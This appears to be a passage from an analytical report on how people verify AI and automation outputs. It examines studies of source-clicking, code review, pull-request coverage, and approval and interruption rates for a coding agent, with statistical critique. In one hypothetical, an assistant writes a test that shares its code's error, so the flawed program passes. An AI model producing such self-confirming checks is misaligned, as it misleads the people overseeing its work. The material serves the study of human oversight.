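Accuracy was so low when Theta was wrong partly because the researchers chose difficult questions, which fewer than half of the people in a pilot test had answered correctly.

People who opened a source did better, but they still missed most of the errors. Of the 154 times that someone opened a source for a wrong response, they agreed with Theta anyway 97 times. Suppose that some of these people checked thoroughly and always found the error, while for the rest the click made no difference, so that they were right as often as people who opened nothing. The share who checked thoroughly would then be

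(37.0 − 24.2) / (100 − 24.2) = 17%

or about one in six.

People also took longer when they opened a source, averaging 2.11 minutes per question, compared with 1.08 minutes when they had links but opened none. Across right and wrong responses together, their accuracy was 60.1% when they clicked and 49.2% when they did not. Even if clicking caused this whole difference, spending 62 extra seconds to gain 10.9 percentage points would be worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong answer was worth more than about nine and a half minutes of the person's time (62/0.109 = 569 seconds). Participants received the same payment whatever they answered, so by this calculation they had little reason to click.

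### Clicking was a choice

Clicking may not have caused the better answers, because Kim and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to click. As in the study of recruiters, the people who clicked may have been more careful. Others may have clicked because they already doubted the response, and might have rejected it even without looking at a source.

Ratings of the responses fit the second explanation. When Theta was wrong, people who had opened a source rated Theta's justification at 4.08 out of 7 on average, while those who had not rated it at 4.87. But people gave these ratings after they had the chance to open a source, so reading it may have lowered their opinion.

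The researchers did randomise which responses came with links, which allows a fairer comparison. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 27.4% of the time with links and 19.5% without, a gain of 7.9 percentage points. If links help only the people who open them, the whole gain came from the 25% of cases in which someone opened one, and accuracy in those cases must have risen by about 7.9/0.25 = 32 points. That is far more than the 12.8-point difference between the last two columns of the table. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 51 points even if we treat all the answers as independent.

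It also depends on unopened links having no effect, which is doubtful. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made a response more credible, and 29 said that they had gone against Theta when a response had no links. To measure the effect of reading a source, researchers would have to randomise the reading, for instance by displaying the relevant passage next to half of the responses.

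### Fewer clicks, similar accuracy

If source checks prevent errors, a change that makes people check less should make them less accurate. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from a language model. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or use a Google search panel beside it.

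One group saw only the answers. The other three also saw how uncertain the model was about either the whole answer, each step of its reasoning or each word. The group shown uncertainty for each reasoning step saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a percentage for each.

People who saw this diagram clicked on fewer links than people who saw only the answers (an estimated 0.318 per answer versus 0.557) and made fewer searches (0.247 versus 0.342). The two groups agreed with the model about equally often (66.9% versus 67.4%) and were about equally accurate (64.6% versus 65.7%).

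It isn't clear whether the link figures are clicks per answer or the share of answers with a click. The paper's text treats clicking as a yes-or-no outcome for each answer. But for wrong answers in the group without uncertainty scores, its table gives 85.1%, with a confidence interval from 67.0% to 103.3%, which extends above the 100% limit for a share.

The interval is also too wide for 85.1% to be the share of answers that people checked. The group had 48 people, who each saw four wrong answers. The margin of error for a share would be widest if each person had opened links for either all four answers or none, and even then it would be about 10 percentage points. The table gives 18. The value makes more sense as 85.1 clicks per 100 answers, with some answers receiving several clicks. The text and the table also give different figures for people who saw the diagram. It is therefore safer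 to say that clicks fell by about 43% than to say what share of answers people checked.

Participants' own reports don't reliably show how often they checked sources. When the model was right, people who saw the diagram said that linked sources had informed 43.9% of their decisions. For the same decisions, the table gives a click value of 20.2%, and the text gives a lower one. Whether this value counts clicks or answers with a click, people opened a link for at most about 20% of the answers. They may have counted a source as used because they saw its name under the answer.

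Although accuracy hardly changed, the lost checks may still have been useful. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, accuracy was 10.9 points higher when people opened a source. If each lost click would have helped that much, 24 fewer clicks per 100 answers would have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. The observed fall was 1.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly an 8-point fall to a 6-point rise, so the experiment was too small to detect a fall of the expected size.

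Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram for internal verification instead of checking elsewhere. But the percentages came from the same model as the answer, so they are not raw data. They could also mislead. In the version with a single score, a wrong answer about the side effects of a contraceptive pill had an uncertainty of 42%, lower than the 52% for a right answer about a symptom of spinal arthritis.

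### When the source agrees with the error

Sometimes people can't find the error by checking the cited source. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people recommendations for everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Each person read a brief with three requirements, then received a three-paragraph recommendation with a link to the sources for each paragraph. Half of the participants first answered two questions from the assistant about their preferences.

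Each person made three such decisions, so the experiment produced 540 responses, 360 of which broke one of the requirements. For example, the brief for the smart lock required installation within a week, but the response recommended an arrangement that would take two weeks. The facts in the faulty paragraph matched the sources, so opening them would not have revealed the error. To find it, people had to compare the response with the brief, which stayed on the screen beside it.

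| Measure | Assistant asked questions first | No questions |
|---|---|---|
| Responses for which people opened a source | 37% | 46% |
| Sources opened per response | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Average review time | 55.0 s | 80.7 s |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 52% | 39% |

The differences in review time and acceptance were significant, but those in source use were not. When people opened any sources for a response, they opened three or more on average (1.1/0.37 = 3.0 and 1.6/0.46 = 3.5). Many were evidently looking up several parts of the recommendation, but they couldn't learn from the sources which requirement it broke. A task analysis of the kind used with AutoCAMS would have classified the brief as necessary to check and the sources as relevant at most.

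The review times include a compulsory 20 seconds, because the button for moving on did not work until then. Without those 20 seconds, people who had answered questions spent 35.0 seconds and the others 60.7, which lowers the first group's time from 68% to 58% of the second's. Because of the minimum, we also cannot distinguish someone who would have accepted after three seconds from someone who needed all 20.

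People who had answered the assistant's questions accepted 60% of faulty responses when the error was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was in another part. Neither review time nor source use differed significantly between these cases, so neither measure would have revealed where people were more likely to accept an error.

Zheng and colleagues had also considered using errors that people could find by checking a source. In a pilot test with 21 people, each person saw one response that contradicted its source and one that broke a requirement. Only one person identified the contradiction, and six identified the broken requirement. The researchers left factual errors out of the main study because so few people would have found them.

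Noticing an error did not always lead people to reject it. At the end of the main study, the researchers explained each error and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Participants said yes for 162 of the 360 faulty responses, but in 24% of those cases they had left the faulty paragraph unchanged. Some may have thought the requirement unimportant, and others may have said they had noticed an error that they recognised only after the explanation.

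### Clicks without checks, and checks without clicks

A person may open a source for reasons other than doubting the answer. Many of the sources in the study by Zheng and colleagues were pages of real shops, hotels and restaurants. Someone might open a hotel's page to see pictures of the rooms or to verify the price, and the log would be the same in both cases.

Checking a cited page, however carefully, can show that the chatbot copied it correctly, but the page itself may be wrong. Suppose the chatbot gives Karin an old entrance fee taken from an out-of-date travel blog. She opens the blog, finds the same fee and accepts the answer. To find out whether the fee is right, she would need the museum's own page. A second blog wouldn't help if its author had copied the fee from the first.

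People can also learn something from clicking a link that is broken or irrelevant. Ouyang and Narechania allowed for invented or inaccessible references among those they collected, and gave them the lowest score for accuracy. In the study by Villavicencio and colleagues, broken or irrelevant links made some participants realise that the model could be wrong. A log of such a visit would show a click and a second or two on the page, which looks like a careless check even though the person learned something important.

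People can also find an error without opening a source. Some of the wrong explanations in the experiment by Kim and colleagues contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half.

Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong responses whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. The rate of clicking did not differ significantly between the two kinds of response. Some participants had evidently checked whether the explanation was consistent, as several confirmed in their comments, but a researcher who counted only clicks would have missed this.

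This kind of check works only when an answer happens to contain a contradiction. People can check more answers against what they already know, so a low click rate among experts may be weak evidence that they did not check. Few participants in this experiment could have relied on prior knowledge because the questions were so difficult, so their unopened links are better evidence that they did not check.

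Researchers can tell more reliably whether someone who clicked a source also checked the claim by planting an error that only the cited page reveals. If Karin opens the page, scrolls to the relevant passage and then corrects the claim, she has almost certainly checked it. Without a planted error, researchers can ask her what the passage said, but this has the same problems of memory and expectation as the recall questions in the life-support simulation.

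### Links in everyday searches

Outside experiments, people who use AI have their own reasons to check or not to check. Google now places an AI-generated summary above the results of many searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (July 2025) draws on browsing records that 900 American adults agreed to share. The records cover 68,879 Google searches in March 2025, according to PPC Land's *AI search summaries reduce link clicks for Google users*.

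Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links* reports that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits. Even if every click on a page with a summary was an attempt to check it, people checked summaries through the page's links in at most about 9% of visits.

The fall from 15% to 8% doesn't show that summaries make people check less. Without a summary, a person usually has to open a result to find the answer, so there is nothing yet to verify. With a summary, a click may be a source check or a search for something the summary left out. Google also doesn't add summaries at random. They may appear more often for simple questions, which people would have been less likely to pursue anyway.

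The 1% is also far below the rate in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where people opened a source for 26% of responses. Those participants had to decide on the correct answer to a difficult question, whereas many Google users want a quick fact or a particular website. Neither rate is a good estimate of how often someone would check an answer about their medication.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) recommend that researchers track source clicks and follow-up questions when people use language models to find information. They argue that heavy reliance with little verification may be a sign of overreliance, even when the usual measures suggest that people are using the model appropriately.

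Pew's figures could fit that description, but they would look much the same if most people were asking questions with little at stake, such as when a film came out. Under the cost rule, these people should not click. A browsing record isn't enough to apply that rule, because it includes neither the summaries' error rate nor the harm an error would do.

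## Reviewing generated code and supervising agents

A cited source lets a person check one claim at a time. Two hundred lines of generated code contain far more to check, but a programmer can also run them to see whether they work. Coding agents also edit files, run commands and install software, sometimes working for many minutes. The person supervising can approve each action in advance, which is an opportunity for verification, or watch the agent work and stop it when something looks wrong, which is monitoring.

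The table defines six measures of these activities. A turn is everything an agent does between one instruction and the next.

| Measure | Calculation | What a high value may also mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze on generated code | time looking at generated lines / number of those lines | the code is hard to read |
| Share of time verifying | time spent verifying / length of the session | the assistant makes many suggestions |
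| Tests before acceptance | suggestions tested before acceptance / suggestions accepted | the tests contain the same mistake as the code |
| Edits after acceptance | accepted suggestions later edited / suggestions accepted | the person changed their mind about what they wanted |
| Approval rate | actions approved / actions the agent asked about | the actions were fine |
| Interruption rate | turns the person stopped / all turns | the person forgot to mention something earlier |

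Running a test counts as checking raw data only if the test is independent of the assistant. Suppose Karin asks for a program that gives children under 12 a half-price museum ticket, and the assistant writes one that also gives the discount to 12-year-olds. If the assistant also writes a test that expects a 12-year-old to pay half, the program will pass. The log will record that Karin ran a test, even though that test could not have revealed the error.

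### Where programmers look

In *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, Al Madi (2022) had 21 computer science students program a text version of Minesweeper. Each student worked for 20 minutes with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the programmer types, and for 20 minutes with another person. With the partner, the student typed for half the time and watched the partner type for the other half. Eye tracking produced usable data for 15 students.

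| Average | With Copilot | Typing, with a partner | Watching a partner type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixations per word or symbol | 2.10 | 2.38 | 2.33 |
| Looking time per word or symbol | 585 ms | 696 ms | 664 ms |
| Lines of code, adjusted for time | 19 | 11 | 15 |

Al Madi concludes that programmers pay less visual attention to generated code, possibly because of automation bias. Students using Copilot spent 12% less time looking at each word or symbol than students watching a partner write code. This is the fairest comparison because people who type code look at it in order to write it.

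But the students also had more code to look at with Copilot. If lines were equally long and students looked at all of them, they would have spent 12% more time looking at code with Copilot (19 × 585 = 11,115) than when watching a partner (15 × 664 = 9,960). They may therefore have looked less at each symbol because they were short of time. The experiment had no planted errors, so it can't show whether the shorter looks made anyone miss one.

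Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, did use code with known errors. They wrote prompts that led Copilot to make 12 mistakes across three Java programs, then gave 28 people, mostly students, 20 minutes per program to find and repair the mistakes. An eye tracker and a code-editor plug-in recorded what they did. The published log samples are timestamped September and November 2022, so the study, like Al Madi's, tested an early version of Copilot.

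The researchers told half of the participants that Copilot had written the code. Of the 14 they did not tell, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised.

| Average | Told | Not told | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors repaired | 57.7% | 44.6% | .04 |
| Time in fixations, per program | 254 s | 207 s | .05 |
| Searches through the code, per program | 4.6 | 2.8 | .08 |
| Uses of Copilot, per program | 11.2 | 6.1 | .09 |

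People who knew where the code came from looked at it for longer and repaired more errors. The researchers assigned people at random, so knowing the origin probably helped, but the study doesn't show that looking for longer helped. Several of the differences could be due to chance, since the researchers compared the groups on more than a dozen measures. Everyone also knew that their job was to find errors, so the study doesn't measure how often people check generated code unprompted.

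Tang and colleagues also conclude that people who knew the code's origin paid relatively more attention to the prompts, which appeared as comments in the code. But they report a higher ratio of time on code to time on comments for that group (0.233 versus 0.179), which would mean the opposite. They may have inverted the ratio, because 0.233 would mean that people spent about four times as long on the comments as on the code. Either way, the ratio's correlation with repairing errors was only 0.10.

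The editor logs also show that, on average, people tested the code by running a program about 7.5 times and using the debugger, which steps through code line by line, 2.4 times. Participants announced when they thought they had finished each part, so researchers could use such logs to count the tests a person ran before accepting the code.

### Checking after clicking "accept"

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) measured how much of a working session goes into checking, which neither gaze nor the number of test runs shows. They had 21 programmers at a large organisation use the August 2022 version of Copilot to complete a short task, which took 12 minutes on average. Right afterwards, each programmer watched a video of their session and labelled every segment with one of 12 activities, such as writing new code or verifying a suggestion.

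Programmers spent an average of 22.4% of the session verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity. This estimate could be too high because the label also covered thinking about a suggestion, and programmers may have been considering whether it was useful rather than whether it was correct. The estimate could also be too low. Each segment had only one label, which had to be a typing activity if the programmer typed at all, so any checking between keystrokes was not counted.

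The labels also captured checking that ordinary logs miss. On 61 occasions, programmers accepted a suggestion and planned to check it later. Some wanted to see the code with syntax highlighting, which Copilot showed only after acceptance, and others wanted to see the next few lines before judging the first.

| What the programmer did | Average checking time until acceptance | Average including checks afterwards |
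|---|---|---|
| Accepted now, planned to check later | 3.25 s | 15.21 s |
| Checked before accepting | 3.96 s | 7.03 s |

If researchers had stopped timing at acceptance, they would have missed more than three quarters of the checking time for the deferred suggestions. However, programmers verified only 53% of these suggestions immediately and may have checked the others later or not at all.

Programmers edited 53% of the suggestions they had put off checking and 18% of those they had verified first. This is consistent with edits after acceptance being a sign of late checking, but programmers may also edit a suggestion because it was incomplete. Code may also go unedited because someone checked it and found it correct, as with text pasted from a chatbot. Mozannar and colleagues suggest measuring how much accepted code remains after, say, ten minutes. This would exclude code that programmers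 accepted only to inspect, but it would count unnoticed errors as successes.

### More code than reviewers can read

In many companies, a second person checks code before it becomes part of the product. A developer submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes, and a colleague comments on it, approves it or asks for changes. The software that manages pull requests records each review.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed such records from an unnamed software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers mainly used two AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code. By the end of the period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's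 label for AI-written code.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so these percentages don't by themselves show that reviewers became careless. If the "before" percentages apply to early 2025, then for every 100 pull requests that grew to 310, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

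Reviewers as a group therefore commented on more pull requests than before. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each commented on about 11% more, which roughly matches He and colleagues' finding that the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month. Checking per reviewer did not fall, while unchecked code grew about ninefold. The share of code that is reviewed can therefore fall because reviewers have more code than they can check, just as an operator can have too many gauges to watch.

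An approval without a comment is as ambiguous as a quick acceptance in the life-support simulation. The reviewer may have read every line and found nothing to say. The developer may also have checked the code thoroughly before submitting it, which the review records would not show. The automated reviews may find errors, but they come from another aid, so they are not evidence that a person checked anything.

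He and colleagues also compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After June 2025, the AI-labelled ones took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion and received about 9% more human comments. Reviewers may have examined them more carefully or left them waiting. The AI-labelled pull requests were about as likely as the others to receive a human review, so the fall in review coverage seems to have affected all code.

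Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But people can undo a faulty change only after they notice the defect, so this share could stay flat if they examined less code and missed more errors. He and colleagues acknowledge that their indicators miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

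They also looked for later bug fixes. In the week after submitting an AI-labelled pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix for the same project than after other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they were probably just busier. The researchers were independent of the company, but it supplied the logs and attached the AI labels, and outsiders can't check them because the data are not public.

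### Approving 97% of requests

An agent can ask its user for permission before it acts, and each decision produces a log entry. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. The company suggests that manual review can become a habit, but notes that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The figure comes from the company's own logs and appears in a post that justifies a change to its product.

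To see what an approval rate can show, let p be the share of actions that the user should refuse, m the share of those that the user approves anyway, and f the share of acceptable actions that the user refuses. Then

approval rate = (1 − p) × (1 − f) + p × m

A 97% approval rate can come from a user who catches every action that deserves refusal or from one who misses more than half of them. If 3% of actions deserve refusal and the user judges every action correctly, the approval rate is 97%. It is also 97% if 5% of actions deserve refusal and the user approves 59% of those and refuses 1% of the acceptable ones.

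### More automatic approval and more interruptions

In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of how people supervise Claude Code. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

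The rise in automatic approval could reflect complacency. After hundreds of sessions without a disaster, people may have stopped checking what the agent does. The rise in interruptions suggests instead that they have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. But interruptions could rise for several reasons even if people were watching no more closely.

One is that interruptions may replace refusals. Suppose Karin approves each action by hand and Jonas lets the agent approve everything. Karin can stop a bad action by refusing permission, but Jonas has to interrupt. If Karin refuses 3% of requests, independently of each other, and a turn contains ten requests, she refuses or interrupts in

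1 − 0.97¹⁰ × 0.95 = 30%

of turns, assuming that she also interrupts 5% of turns and that refusals don't count as interruptions. Jonas interrupts 9% of turns, so he has the higher interruption rate but steps in less than a third as often. With only one request per turn, Karin would step in during about 8% of turns, slightly less often than Jonas.

Experienced users may also give the agent longer tasks. If a person is equally likely to interrupt in every minute, making turns 84% longer would raise the interruption rate from 5% to 9%. This explanation is plausible because The Decoder mentions more ambitious tasks as one likely reason agents are becoming more independent.

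The extra interruptions may all have happened in sessions without automatic approval. Suppose all sessions have the same number of turns and nobody interrupts when approval is automatic. New users would then interrupt 5/80 = 6.25% of turns in their other sessions, and experienced users 9/60 = 15%. The overall rates would still be 5% and 9%, even if nobody watched the automatic sessions. Reporting the interruption rate separately for each kind of session would show where the interruptions happened.

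Experienced users may also have supervised the agent differently from the start, because they used it so heavily. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints the company's text, shows that the figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the end of February, a person had to average nearly five a day. According to the text, some of the change may also come from people adjusting the product to their preferences, since manual approval was the default setting.

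People can't catch every kind of error by watching an agent work. As with brief faults on a gauge, their chance of seeing an error depends on how long it lasts and how often they look. If an agent deletes the wrong files in one second, a user who looks at the screen once a minute has about a 2% chance (1/60) of seeing it happen. The same user would have plenty of time to stop an agent that spends ten minutes building the wrong feature. For quick actions that nobody can undo, interrupting the agent is a poor substitute for requiring approval in advance.

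To tell whether people are complacent or watching effectively, researchers need to know how many errors they miss. The table shows invented figures for 1,000 turns, based on the published interruption rates.

| | New users | Experienced users, if complacent | Experienced users, if watching well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with an error the user should stop | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Turns interrupted | 50 | 90 | 90 |
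| Errors stopped by refusal or interruption | 40 | 20 | 70 |
| Errors missed | 60% | 80% | 30% |

The company's logs record interruptions, but the logs alone don't identify the errors that nobody stopped. Researchers could ask experts to examine a random sample of sessions, including those without interruptions, and identify the actions that a user should have prevented. The researchers would also need to record whether the user stepped in before the damage was done, for example before the agent deleted files.

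An experiment could separate the effect of automatic approval from differences between people and tasks. Researchers could randomly assign programmers to manual or automatic approval, give everyone the same tasks in a copy of a real project, and have the agent take a few actions that would be harmful in the real one. If people with automatic approval interrupted more but missed more of the harmful actions, their interruptions would not have made up for the loss of manual approval. Whether they were complacent would still depend on the standard used to judge their checking.

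## Do these measures predict missed errors?

Suppose a supervisor has logs of how Karin and Jonas checked their last 18 diagnoses and wants to know whether either will miss the aid's next error. Saying that checking "predicts" missed errors can mean three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What researchers have to do to support it |
|---|---|
| Recognition: when the aid fails, people who miss the error check differently from people who catch it | record checking while the aid is wrong, and compare the two groups |
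| Prediction: how people check earlier shows who will miss a later error | record checking before the failure, predict each person's result, and test the predictions on people whose data did not shape the rule |
| Prevention: making people check more reduces the errors they miss | randomly assign people to conditions that change how much they check, and count the misses in each |

The supervisor needs to predict missed errors, while someone who wants to redesign the display needs to know whether more checking would prevent them. One claim can be true without the others. Jonas may check thoroughly on most days but skip the readings on the day the aid fails. His log from that day would then help someone recognize the missed error, but his earlier logs would not have predicted it. Or people who open few readings may be less skilled, in which case their logs would predict errors, but opening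 more readings might not help them.

### How many errors an incomplete check would flag

Suppose that software flagged every diagnosis a student accepted with necessary readings unopened. The share of missed errors that it flags is its sensitivity:

sensitivity = missed errors with an incomplete check / all missed errors

In the life-support simulation, this proportion was 7 of 18 (39%) in the experiment with 42 students and 6 of 11 (55%) in the one with 88. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 20% to 61% and 28% to 79% respectively.

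To judge the flag, we also need its false-alarm rate:

false-alarm rate = caught errors with an incomplete check / all caught errors

The counts of seven and six cover only students who missed the error, so they don't show whether the flag is useful. In the smaller experiment, 24 students caught the error. If two of those 24 had left a reading unopened, the software would have flagged nine students, of whom seven (78%) missed the error. If nine of the 24 had, it would have flagged 16, of whom seven (44%) missed the error. The flag would then be useless, because 43% of all the students missed the error.

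### Unopened drug references

The electronic prescribing experiment provides both rates. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) analysed which drug references the 120 medical students had opened. They left out the scenarios in which the program interrupted students. That left six per student, with one short scenario (three medicines) and one long scenario (eight medicines) in each of three conditions: alerts right, alerts wrong and alerts switched off.

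When the alerts were wrong, a student could make an omission error by prescribing the dangerous medicine and a commission error by leaving out the safe medicine that the software had flagged. The raw data were the entries in the drug reference. In the original experiment, Lyell and colleagues had told students that the alerts were occasionally incorrect and that they should always double-check with this reference.

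| Alerts and medicine | Students opened its reference | Errors if they opened it | Errors if they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off, dangerous medicine | 113 of 240 (47%) | 35% | 57% |
| Right, dangerous medicine | 106 of 240 (44%) | 8% | 9% |
| Wrong, dangerous medicine not flagged | 37 of 240 (15%) | 46% | 83% |
| Wrong, safe medicine flagged | 111 of 227 (49%) | 46% | 83% |

The identical percentages in the last two rows are a coincidence. When the alerts were wrong, students who had not opened the reference made significantly more errors of both kinds. Opening it made little difference when the alerts were correct, because the alert identified the danger.

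These results support recognition, but how well an unopened reference flags an error depends on the kind of error. When the alerts missed the dangerous medicine, students left the reference unopened in 168 of 185 errors (a sensitivity of 91%), but also in 35 of the 55 scenarios in which they caught the danger (a false-alarm rate of 64%). Both rates were lower when the alerts wrongly flagged safe medicines, with a sensitivity of 65% (96 of 147) and a false-alarm rate of 25% (20 of 80).

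The log's 91% is only six percentage points better than random selection. Students left the dangerous medicine's reference unopened in 85% of these scenarios, so a supervisor who picked 85% of the scenarios at random would expect to find 85% of the errors. For the wrongly flagged medicines, the log improves on random selection by 14 points.

Students mainly checked what the alerts pointed to. When the alerts were wrong, students opened the reference entry for the flagged medicine about three times as often as the entry for the dangerous one. Each alert gave direct access to the entry for the medicine it flagged, which made that entry easy to check.

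Air traffic controllers may face a similar problem. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, tried to explain why aircraft over Sweden came too close to each other in 2011 and 2012 even though an automated conflict detection tool was working as designed. They suggest that examining the potential conflicts the tool displays may leave controllers less time to look for conflicts on their own. If so, a controller who carefully checks everything the tool displays could be more likely to miss a conflict it doesn't display.

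### Looking for errors among accepted alerts

In everyday use, nobody knows in advance which alerts are wrong. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 alerts if 10% were false and doctors responded as these students did.

| What the doctor does | True alerts | False alerts | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the alert without opening the reference | 458 | 42 | 8.5% |
| Follows the alert after opening the reference | 368 | 22 | 5.8% |

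A pharmacist who used the log to review only the alerts that doctors had followed without opening the reference would find one false alert in about every 12, compared with one in about every 14 without the log. The log helps little because students opened the reference about as often for true alerts as for false ones, and most unchecked alerts are true.

The time students spent reading was an even weaker guide. In scenarios where students opened at least one reference, Lyell and colleagues estimated that those who made an omission error spent 24.7% of their time on references, compared with 28.4% for those who did not (p = .035). The median time for a short scenario was 2 minutes 45 seconds, so the difference is about six seconds. An average difference this small can be real but useless for deciding whether a particular student has checked enough.

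### Gaze around a failure

In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), 73 people monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two errors, one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm.

People who detected the failures looked at the centre feed for longer and moved their gaze to it more often. In a two-minute period centred on the failure, those who detected the false alarm also had a more complex scan pattern than those who didn't. But about half of that period came after the failure, and someone who notices something odd will probably look around for an explanation, so the complex scan may be a result of noticing the failure. To find out whether it helped people notice, researchers would have to compare gaze in the minute before the failure.

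A measure may also predict missed errors for one kind of failure and not for another. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, a 2019 experiment with 96 people, participants failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. An analysis that combined the two would mix cases where people have to find something themselves with cases where the automation points them to something that isn't there.

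Bruder and Hasse (2020), in *What the eyes reveal*, came closer to prediction by recording the eye movements of 101 people as they monitored an automated system that failed at irregular intervals. When people detected a failure, they had looked at the relevant information more often and more intensively, especially just before and during the failure. The difference before the failure can't be a reaction to it, but it may only show that these people happened to be looking in the right place, not that they were generally better monitors.

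Bruder and Hasse report that eye movements predicted about 75.6% of failure detections. How good this is depends on how often people detected failures. If the figure is the share of all cases classified correctly, and people detected 75% of the failures, then someone who predicted detection every time would be right in 75% of cases without any eye-movement data.

The distinction between recognizing and predicting missed failures matters for how these results would be used. *Eye movement indicators for successful failure detection* (Hasse and Bruder) discusses adding eye tracking to the tests used to select pilots and air traffic controllers. An employer would need to know that an applicant's gaze during the test predicts which failures they will detect at work. Gaze during a failure that the applicant has just missed adds little, because the test has already recorded the miss.

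### Models that classify missed warnings

Li and Li (2024), in *Vigilant Air Traffic Control*, trained models to recognise from gaze whether a person had missed a warning. Their 26 participants watched a 50-minute recording of simulated air traffic, counted aircraft, and recorded the type of each of 189 warnings. Each warning stayed on the screen for ten seconds and could have one of four outcomes:

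- the person never fixated it
- the person fixated it but did not record it
- the person recorded the wrong type
- the person recorded it correctly

The best model identified the outcome in 74% of cases, compared with about 26% for always guessing the most common outcome. *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware* (Li, Li and Lyu, 2025) reports that up to 80% of classifications were correct (the precision) for a model that could also use how closely the warnings followed one another.

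Part of this success follows from the definitions. A warning that the person never fixated has a fixation count of zero, which was one of the model's inputs. Several models identified these warnings almost perfectly. If the best model got all 108 right, its accuracy on the other three outcomes was about 65%.

The length of the recordings may also have helped the models. The researchers used gaze only up to the moment a person recorded a warning, or for the full ten seconds if the person didn't record it. A longer recording leaves more time for blinks and fixations, so a model could partly detect whether the person had responded. This would not help warn a controller in time, because the model would have to wait for the response or for the warning to disappear.

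The test of the models has another weakness. Li and Li used five-fold cross-validation, which means dividing the data into five parts, training a model on four and testing it on the fifth. They do not mention keeping all of one person's warnings in the same part. If a person's warnings are in both the training and test data, a model can learn which errors tend to go with that person's way of moving their eyes, and then score well on their other warnings. An employer or a hospital needs to know how well the model works for people whose data it was not trained on. Researchers can test this by leaving out one person at a time, training the model on everyone else and testing it on that person.

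The models also classified a much more even mix of outcomes than the full experiment produced, with about 100 examples of each. Of the experiment's 4,914 warnings (26 × 189), participants failed to record 437 and misidentified 95, about 11% in all. For warnings that participants fixated but did not record, the best model had a precision of 82%, or about 89 correct classifications and 20 false ones. If the false ones were spread evenly over the other outcomes, the same model would produce about 308 false classifications in the full experiment, and its precision would fall to 22%.

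Finally, the warnings in this experiment were part of the task, and participants failed by not responding to them properly. When someone misses an aid's error, the aid has given a wrong warning or none at all. A model that recognises when a controller has overlooked an alarm may therefore not recognise when a controller has trusted a faulty one.

### Why earlier checking is a weak predictor

The life-support experiments gave conflicting results on whether checking predicts missed errors. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students who later followed the wrong diagnosis had opened far fewer of the relevant readings on earlier faults than the other students had. Manzey and colleagues found no such gap. Both experiments had too few students to settle the question.

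Suppose that 42 students face one wrong diagnosis, and ten miss the error. The researcher finds that five of the ten, but only eight of the other 32, had often skipped readings on earlier faults. The odds of missing the error are therefore three times as high for students who skipped readings:

odds ratio = (5/8) / (5/24) = 3

To find the uncertainty, we take the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is approximately

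√(1/5 + 1/5 + 1/8 + 1/24) = 0.75

This gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 13 for the odds ratio, so skipping readings could slightly reduce the odds of an error or multiply them by as much as 13.

Recruiting more people who catch the error would barely help. Even with 1,000 of them instead of 32, in the same proportions, the interval would still run from 0.9 to 10, because most of the uncertainty comes from the ten misses. If one student in eight missed the error, as in the experiment with 88 students, the researcher would need about 250 students, including about 31 who missed it, for an 80% chance of detecting an association of this strength.

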